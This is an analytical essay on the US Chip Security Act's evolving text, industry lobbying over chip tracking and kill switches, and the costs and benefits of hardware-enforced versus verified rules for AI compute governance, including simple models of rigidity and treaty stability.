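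Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later with sponsors from both parties. They wanted to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, backed the Act as a way to protect America's lead in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. The Act covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not restrict which models an American company trains at home. Researchers had proposed chips that would limit dangerous training runs, but the idea that won support in Congress was controlling who gets the chips.

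### How the text changed

The original bill for the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. It was more specific about the first mechanisms, which had to verify a chip's location. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require them on every advanced AI chip before export.

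A second stage could have gone much further. Commerce and the Defense Department would have had a year to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was doing and to "modify the functionality" of chips acquired illegally. They would also have had to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale, which nobody has yet published. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. The bill did not rule out kill switches, so smuggled chips might have stopped working within about three years.

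A replacement text from July 2025, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), was more cautious and extended the first deadline to a year. Acceptable mechanisms now included periodic on-site audits, certificates from US companies that kept control of their chips, and timed signals to a trusted server. The draft also appears to drop checks on a chip's work from the study. Under a new clause, the Act did not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to make location hardware compulsory.

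The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The passages that Rehman quotes from it differ from the original bill in several ways:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism | The same, with periodic on-site audits given as an example |
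| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for rules on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

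If the committee's text became law in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until December 2030. Under the original bill, the latest dates would have been June 2027 and December 2029. The change from "must" to "may" probably matters more than the delay, because Commerce could complete the study, find a stronger mechanism appropriate, and still lawfully require nothing.

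Audits are worth allowing because some data centres have no outside connection, for security, and a chip there cannot respond to a distant server. CAIS Action Fund proposes audits for such sites. But Commerce chooses the mechanism and could accept audits everywhere. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knew that auditors came every January could use the chips somewhere else from February to December.

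Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, but the July 2025 draft already contained the one-year deadline and the audits, eight months before the association's public objections of March 2026, so any pressure that produced those changes must have come before that draft. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires showing that the changes harmed the public, and six months was a short time to set up a worldwide system. The committee's unanimous vote doesn't settle the matter, because its members may have thought the text sensible, or the text may no longer have threatened anyone with much influence.

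### Feasibility, backdoors and who would gain

Trade associations doubted that tracking was feasible. In a letter that CAIS Action Fund quotes, they asked for proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody can provide such proof before the technology is deployed globally.

CSIS objected to the original six-month deadline because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But its cost estimates suggest that a software version would be much easier. It estimated that the necessary firmware update would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Designing a single leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. CSIS also warned that smugglers could fool the system with proxies, which relay messages through another computer. Proxies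 would work against a check based on internet addresses, but not against one based on signal timing, because a relay only adds delay.

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the remark. But Foster's account fits Nvidia's statement, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, that software location checks were "technically feasible to develop". The Semiconductor Industry Association may still have been right to call the requirements "untested", since nobody has shown that such a system would catch determined smugglers around the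 world.

Nvidia's public campaign, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", was about security. In August 2025 it argued that such features would give hackers a way into the chip and create other weaknesses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off-switch, because an attacker who gained control of it might shut down data centres in many countries at once.

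The argument is weaker against a location check that cannot stop the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could also make chips less secure, and CSIS warns that attackers could exploit a chip's regular messages to an outside server. CAIS Action Fund responds that the check would use attestation channels that Nvidia's customers already have. The extra risk is probably small for those customers, but it would be greater for a site that had deliberately disconnected from the internet, which is another reason to allow audits there.

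Nvidia also said that software features "controlled by the user" were not hardware backdoors. That distinction became harder to maintain on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that foreign cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, a day before Jensen Huang was due to face questions in Congress about reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. On 3 December Huang told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

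Nvidia may have changed its position because of the evidence of smuggling, or because it preferred its own system to one that Commerce might choose. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a chip security mechanism, Nvidia would be checking its own customers. CSET's researchers had recommended a certified third party for this job.

Security start-ups that want to sell location checks have a financial interest in a strict law, since it would guarantee them customers. CAIS Action Fund cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 as evidence that the technology is ready. A prototype can show that the method works, but not that it would withstand an attack by the chip's owner. CSIS wanted NIST to test the products before any mandate, partly to weed out "unproven startup claims". Testing would delay the mandate, which would suit companies that opposed it, but without testing Commerce would have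 to rely on the sellers' assurances.

Some of the bill's supporters want it to do more than others admit. CAIS Action Fund assures critics that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But both the original bill and the committee's text allow Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because it could help governments verify a future treaty on AI. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. These aims are defensible, but they give foreign buyers reason to suspect that more controls will follow location checks.

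### Into the annual defence bill

Few bills on chip exports become law on their own, so the sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had drafted an amendment to add the Chip Security Act to the previous year's defence bill. Another version, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, was for the 2027 bill and began with a new assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress.

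House and Senate leaders eventually agreed to include the Act and two other chip export bills in the defence bill. They still needed the approval of Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. It adds requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act. It still had to pass both chambers and go to the president.

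Attaching the Act to the defence bill improves its chances, because few members will vote against military funding over a clause about chips. It also gives a handful of leaders and committee chairs a lot of influence over the wording. Faisal reports that negotiators softened one of the other two bills, so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted chip-making machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The previous year, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to remove a different export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting it.

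### Buyers who do not trust the chip

Foreign buyers have no vote in Congress, but they can influence what goes into a chip by refusing to buy it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' location or be disabled remotely. The Trump administration had agreed only weeks earlier to allow H20 sales again.

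Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any backdoors. The allegation is not evidence that they did, and the Chinese government had its own reason to make it. According to CSIS, Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip makers such as Biren and Moore Threads. But Nvidia would have struggled to prove its denial, because a buyer cannot easily inspect everything inside a finished chip. Cotton's bill, which proposed a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, had also been public for more than two months. American proposals to control chips may therefore damage trust before anyone builds the controls.

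CSIS expects distrust to spread beyond China. Governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and Europe might choose suppliers that seem more neutral, and firms in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit. CSIS compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried that the US could control the jet through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence were also reasons, so it is unclear from this case how much the worry about software mattered.

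The comparison is also imperfect because a country that rejects the F-35 can buy another advanced fighter. Buyers of AI chips have few alternatives to Nvidia, and CAIS Action Fund notes that China cannot yet meet world demand. Most foreign customers would probably accept a location check for now. They would have more reason to change suppliers if the check became an off-switch, and doing so would be easier once Nvidia's competitors caught up.

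Supporters argue that verification could increase exports. When officials cannot track chips, they must either restrict sales to a whole region or accept some smuggling. In a hypothetical case, officials will tolerate losing 50 chips from sales to one country. If they expect smugglers to divert 10% of untracked chips, they can approve sales of 500. If tracking reduces the expected share to 1%, they can approve 5,000. The original bill contains the same argument, with a prediction of "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries.

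This is a good argument for honest buyers, but the bill promised them very little. It would have required Commerce to report to Congress each year for several years, with any recommendations for loosening controls on chips that had the mechanisms. The July draft added the possibility of faster licences for chips with stronger mechanisms. A customer would have to accept the tracking first and hope that a later administration delivered the larger shipments. Some customers will doubt that it would, given how often Washington has changed its rules on selling chips to China. North and Weingast's work on credible limits suggests that a law prohibiting the US government from using kill switches would give buyers more confidence than a clause that merely does not require them.

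CSIS prefers voluntary verification, in which trustworthy buyers get easier access to chips if they agree to checks. Smugglers would not volunteer, but officials could concentrate on the customers who refused. Buyers might resent this system less because they could decline the checks, although that choice would mean little to those who had no other way to get the chips.

### Officials with better information

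Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the committee's text does not require a tag. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for that version (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. Only the trackers involve the chip. The legal attestations are statements by companies, not the signed messages that a chip produces.

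Suppose Commerce chooses signal timing and smugglers take a chip from Malaysia to China. The chip is now too far from the server that checks its location to respond in time. Its exporter reports the failure, and an official decides whether to investigate. Meanwhile, the chip keeps training models at full speed. If Commerce chooses audits instead, an inspector has to notice the chip is missing. Signal timing is verification, with evidence from the device, while audits are ordinary administration. Neither is a hardware-enforced rule, because the chip never blocks any use.

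The Act could still help an understaffed agency that wants to catch smugglers, but it offers little protection against officials who do not want to enforce the rule. Commerce, which dropped the AI Diffusion rule, would choose the mechanism, decide whether to require a stronger one and respond to reports of missing chips. The licences that Foster wants for 2027 could stop a chip from working, but Foster's bill would have to pass the same Congress, and Nvidia and its trade association would have another chance to shape the text.

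## When a rule that is hard to change is the wrong rule

The last premise of the argument for hardware is that making a rule hard to change is worth the loss of flexibility. This could be false even if the other four premises were true. Suppose Foster's bill passed and the chips it required worked as their designers hoped. Nobody could break them, the limit they enforced seemed sensible, and the key holders resisted every threat. A year later, officials might still discover that the limit was in the wrong place.

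### Useful changes and harmful ones

People will keep trying to change any rule on AI. Say that a share q of their attempts is harmful, as when a developer lobbies for an exemption it should not have, and that each of these would do harm H if it succeeded. The other attempts are useful, as when officials correct a badly chosen threshold, and each would bring a benefit B. Suppose also that a weak institution would let every change through, while hardware would block them all. Rigidity then pays only if

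qH > (1 − q)B

With the invented values q = 0.2 and B = 1, blocking everything avoids as much loss as it gives up in benefit when H = 4. If H is 10, it avoids an average loss of 2 per attempt and gives up a benefit of 0.8, so the rigid rule is better. If H is 3, it avoids a loss of only 0.6 and still gives up 0.8, so even the weak institution would be better.

Few institutions are that weak. If a regulator already stops a share r of the harmful changes and allows the useful ones, hardware adds only (1 − r)qH. With H = 10, a chip is still better than a regulator that stops half of the harmful changes (1 against 0.8), but worse than one that stops 70% (0.6 against 0.8).

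These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because nobody has measured q, H or B for any rule on AI. The formula is also easy to abuse, since someone who sets H at 10,000 can justify locking a rule even if only one attempted change in 5,000 is harmful. Anyone who wants to lock a rule should therefore have to show that relaxing that particular rule would make a catastrophe noticeably more likely.

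The share of attempts to change a rule that are harmful, q, probably falls as the rule ages. In the first year, most of the pressure may come from companies that the rule has just stopped from doing something profitable. Five years later, many proposed changes may be overdue corrections. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the harm a bad change must do to justify rigidity rises from 1 to 19 times the benefit of a useful change. Some overdue corrections would make the rule stricter, since better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed limit on operations.

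A rule that is hard to change makes the most sense where a single mistake would be irreversible. If officials even briefly relaxed the rule that keeps a dangerous model on approved machines, someone could copy the model and nobody could recall the copies. The same may be true of a training run that could produce a system its developers cannot control. The case is weaker for export quotas, because a quota that is too strict costs sales, one that is too loose helps a rival, and reasonable governments disagree about which is worse. A similar problem arises with misinformation, since a chip that enforced one definition of it would mainly protect the views of whoever wrote the definition. Aarne and Petrie set aside bias and misinformation because states disagree about what these words mean and the problems are not clearly matters of international security.

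Removing an entry from the list of DNA sequences that a synthesiser must not make could be disastrous, but the list needs new entries whenever researchers discover another danger. It should therefore be hard to shorten and easy to extend.

### Laws that nobody can break

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for controls that determine what people can do, as opposed to rules about what they ought to do. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he imagines a golf club whose members at first keep their carts off the greens out of consideration. Later the club fines offenders, and finally it buys carts that stop before they reach a green. The members then no longer need to think about why they should protect the greens. Brownsword worries that people who live among such devices have fewer chances to do the right thing because it is right. For AI,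 the worry is also practical, because a developer's staff might stop asking whether a training run is dangerous once they know that the chip would block a forbidden one.

Michael Rich's article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) discusses a device that would stop a car from starting if its driver was drunk. People often object that such devices also stop innocent people, but this objection weakens as the sensors improve. Even a perfect sensor would stop a drunk driver who needs to take a badly injured passenger to hospital. Many legal systems excuse people who break a rule to prevent something worse. When Germany legalised highly automated driving in 2017, it required that the driver be able to override or switch off the system at any time.

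A health agency might face the same problem during an epidemic, if it wanted to exceed a training limit to design a vaccine. Under a statute, it could go ahead and defend its decision afterwards. With locked chips, it would first have to persuade the key holders, and if the limit was part of the circuit, the agency could not exceed it.

Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law* that perfect enforcement can stop the law from developing. A rule describes the conduct lawmakers wanted when they wrote it, but society changes. People who break an outdated rule, openly or not, signal to lawmakers and judges that it no longer fits. Custers compares this to evolution, in which small errors in copying DNA produce the variety that lets a species adapt. Technology that prevents every breach removes the similar variety in people's behaviour. It also leaves the courts with fewer disputes to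 decide. For example, a website that offers only a box to tick prevents users from crossing out an unfair clause and arguing about it later, as they could with a paper contract.

Judges and inspectors also lose the power to fit the response to the violation. An inspector who found a training run 1% over the limit could issue a warning, but a chip with a fixed limit would stop the run whatever the reason. Designers can make enforcement less abrupt. Under the rules Gomes proposes, a chip that misses a required check-in loses some of its capabilities but does not shut down immediately.

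The best reply to Custers is that society can learn from breaches only if it survives them. A failed variation usually harms one organism and leaves the species intact. Similarly, when jaywalkers ignore a crossing, a city can conclude that it is in the wrong place and move it. If one forbidden training run caused a catastrophe that society did not survive, nobody could use the lesson. The objection is therefore strong against rules that prevent modest harms and weak against the few rules that pass the test of qH. The owners of large clusters are also mostly rich companies with lawyers, so they can challenge a bad rule without resorting to civil disobedience.

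They could go to court before breaking anything, as companies often do with new regulations. But winning might not unlock the chips, because a judge cannot alter a limit etched in silicon or compel foreign key holders to sign an update. Voters can elect a legislature that repeals a statute, but an international ruleset would stay in force until other countries agreed to change it.

Treaties also bind later governments, but they usually allow withdrawal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An agreement enforced by chips would need a similar way to withdraw that the other members could not block.

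### Controls that outgrow their purpose

A rule can also be wrong because someone later uses the mechanism behind it for a different purpose. Vipra calls this "function creep" in the 2024 essay *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. For example, the police may introduce facial recognition to look for missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government that could monitor and stop dangerous training might use that power against work it merely found inconvenient, or against the rivals of a company it favoured.

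Vipra's second concern is commercial. Software locks that protect films and music have tied customers to particular sellers and made it hard to preserve old works. If chips needed temporary licences, their designer could influence what customers did with them long after the sale. The designer might charge more for training than for running finished models, or refuse a licence to a customer that was becoming a competitor. Vipra fears this would harm newcomers in a market that a few firms already dominate.

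These worries are more serious because a control can keep its side effects after it stops serving its original purpose. Vipra expects American restrictions to encourage China and others to develop their own chips. If they succeeded, the locks would no longer restrain China, but they would still give governments and chip companies power over everyone who had bought American chips. In the formula, qH would shrink while the cost of rigidity stayed the same.

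Vipra's essay discussed proposals, so it could not cite a case of function creep in AI chips. Later events give the concern some support, since the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every covered chip, and Foster wants licences to follow. But Foster has stated this aim publicly and needs another vote in Congress to achieve it. Function creep is a greater danger when officials can add a new use by signing an update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could limit the system to genuine threats to international security and write that limit into their laws or constitutions. This would help in countries where courts can enforce such limits against the government.

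### Keeping the controls in data centres

The usual answer to fears of surveillance is that the controls would cover only data-centre chips. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), which defends Plan A, a proposal for the US and China to slow AI development together. Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, doctors and patients put up with forms and occasional shortages, and almost nobody else notices. His rough guess is that the chip industry would go from about average regulation to heavier regulation than 95% of American industries.

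Phones and laptops would be exempt. An H100 costs about $40,000. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

This is a good answer for now, but Alexander acknowledges its limits. If consumer hardware production were heading for about twice today's level, Plan A might cap it or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. After 2030, the plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hobbyists who build home machines from old server parts could be affected earlier, because today's data-centre chips will be sold second-hand in the next decade. The exemption therefore depends on where future officials set the limit, and they would have a reason to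 change it as home computers improved.

Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time. Aarne and Petrie describe the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so an owner's chips can be disabled only if all of those states refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two governments has a 20% chance of abusing its power to stop chips, independently of the other. The chance of a wrongful shutdown is 36% if either government can order one, and 4% if both have to refuse a licence. But if each also has an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous run under pressure, the run goes ahead 4% of the time when both must agree and 36% of the time when one approval is enough. Letting either government stop the chips therefore protects better against catastrophic risks but leaves owners less free to use their chips.

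A baseline ruleset would reduce what an owner could lose by guaranteeing a minimum of computing, whatever the key holders want. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. For location limits, they suggest a chip could contact the trusted server without identifying itself, so that the server's operator could not single out one company's chips by ignoring their messages.

Verification carries less risk of abuse than enforcement. Petrie and colleagues argue that it would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The owner would also know what a chip was proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. But if the same government decided who could buy more chips, it could punish a refusal by denying the owner more. And to show that no forbidden run had taken place, an owner would have to account for everything its chips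 had done. In a 2018 ruling on automatic number-plate checks, Germany's Constitutional Court said that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without having to account for their honesty. A company with 20,000 AI chips has a weaker claim to be left alone than a driver, but a university laboratory might have a stronger one.

Aarne and Petrie expect states to adopt a system like theirs only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons. Supporters argue that governments that believed this would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that chips that revealed only whether a developer had kept a rule could be less intrusive than inspectors reading its files. This argument is more persuasive for verification than for enforcement, which would give the same frightened governments a new way to stop people's work.

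### When a secret breach leaves the other side bound

Rival states are supposed to value a rule built into chips mainly because it is hard to change. A state that can make its own chips could still leave an agreement by producing new ones without the enforcement mechanism, but this would happen gradually, giving the others time to react. The danger is that one side secretly learns to unlock its existing chips while the other side's remain restricted.

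This is why Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification to be more stable. Their condition for a stable agreement, again, is

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

Here W is the value of winning the race, D is the chance of catastrophe, and P is the first cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Verification should keep P fairly close to 50%, but locks on the honest side's chips raise it.

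Suppose P is 60% under verification and 85% under enforced rules, both invented figures. D is 10%, the value Aarne and Petrie use in their example. They base it partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The table shows the expected value of cheating, which must stay below 1.

| Value of winning (W) | Verification | Enforced rules |
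|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.65: stable | 0.92: stable |
| 1.5 | 0.81: stable | 1.15: unstable |
| 2 | 1.08: unstable | 1.53: unstable |

The choice between the two systems affects the outcome only when W is between about 1.3 and 1.85. Below that range, both sides keep the agreement under either system, and above it they keep it under neither. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a reasonable middle value, but they note that W would be somewhere between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount. Their preference for verification therefore depends on states wanting dominance only moderately more than security.

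The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a government would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3, the expected value of cheating becomes

(1 − D) × (P × W + (1 − P) × 0.3)

With W = 1.5 and D = 10%, cheating is worthwhile once P exceeds about 68%, down from 74% in the original version. The agreement is slightly more fragile, but as before, verification passes the test and enforced rules do not.

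In the original model, a race can be so dangerous that cheating is never worthwhile, even for a side that is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when D > 1/W, but their own condition gives D > 1 − 1/W. With W = 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%, so fear of catastrophe can sustain such an agreement at a much lower level of danger than they state.

Verification leaves chips unlocked, so if the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use all of them for whatever the agreement had prohibited. This would make a collapse more dangerous, but it would also give both sides more reason to keep the agreement, which can make it more stable. If the unlocked chips raised D to 30%, cheating at W = 1.5 would be worthwhile only if P was above 95%.

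The formula also leaves out how often each side gets a chance to cheat. A government can break a verified agreement whenever it chooses, but to break enforced rules it must first find a way to unlock chips in large numbers, and it may never succeed. Enforced rules should therefore lead to fewer breaches but make each one more damaging. Which effect is larger depends on how secure the chips are, so states have good reason to prefer verification until someone has shown that the locks would hold.

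The result does not apply to terrorists or smugglers, because the threat of retaliation would not deter them. An enforced rule would keep working on stolen chips, whereas verification would reveal only that the chips were missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest using chips to block the few most dangerous kinds of training, while states rely on verified test results for other powerful models. This would limit hard-to-change rules to the cases where H was largest.

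### Rules that expire

Another way to limit the damage from a bad rule is to make it temporary, as owners do when they lock their own chips under a binding commitment. If people are equally likely to discover a mistake at any point, they would have to live with it for another three months on average under a six-month lock, compared with two years under a limit etched into chips that stay in use for four years.

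Petrie and colleagues suggest that rivals could take turns locking their chips in stages, each locking some after seeing that the other had done so. If they locked a tenth at a time, the side that moved first would never risk more than a tenth of its chips on the other's good faith.

A short lock protects less well against patient opponents. A minister who wants an exception can wait six months and then pressure whoever decides whether to renew the lock. Temporary locks therefore work best against sudden temptations, such as a rival's breakthrough or a crisis in which leaders might act too quickly.

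In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Congress also set an expiry date for Section 702, a surveillance power it created in 2008, but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it does not ensure that they decide well.

With chips, much depends on what happens when nobody renews the rule.

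| When the rule expires | Who gains by blocking renewal |
|---|---|
| The chip becomes unrestricted | Anyone who dislikes the limit |
| The chip stops | Anyone who can survive the shutdown and wants concessions |
| The chip falls back to a baseline ruleset | Anyone who prefers the baseline to the current rule |

The third arrangement would make a deadlock less harmful. Aarne and Petrie imagine a baseline that would let chips keep running existing AI systems but not develop new ones. If governments could not agree on an update, a hospital could keep using its diagnostic model while work on more powerful models stopped. Some governments might even accept a rule that let any major power block new development, since a deadlock would no longer shut down the whole industry.

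A fallback of this kind also lowers B in the formula, because blocking a useful change does less harm if most ordinary work can continue. If B fell from 1 to 0.3, rigidity would cause a loss of only 0.24 per attempt. It would then be worthwhile even at H = 3, where it avoids a loss of 0.6.

Gomes would start with three lighter rules, none of which limits what a developer may train. Two require only signed records of large training runs and regular check-ins, and the third would prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models. An early mistake would therefore mostly create needless paperwork. Governments could add restrictions later, once they had seen how the system worked, but by then developers would know which restrictions were coming and would have had time to organise against them.

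The baseline ruleset is also the hardest of these ideas to build. Engineers would have to define "small" clusters and "existing" systems precisely enough for a chip to check, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early devices could do this. The baseline is a fallback meant to soften a rigid system, but it would be one of the hardest rules on the chip to change, because an owner who found a loophole in it would have no reason to install a fix.
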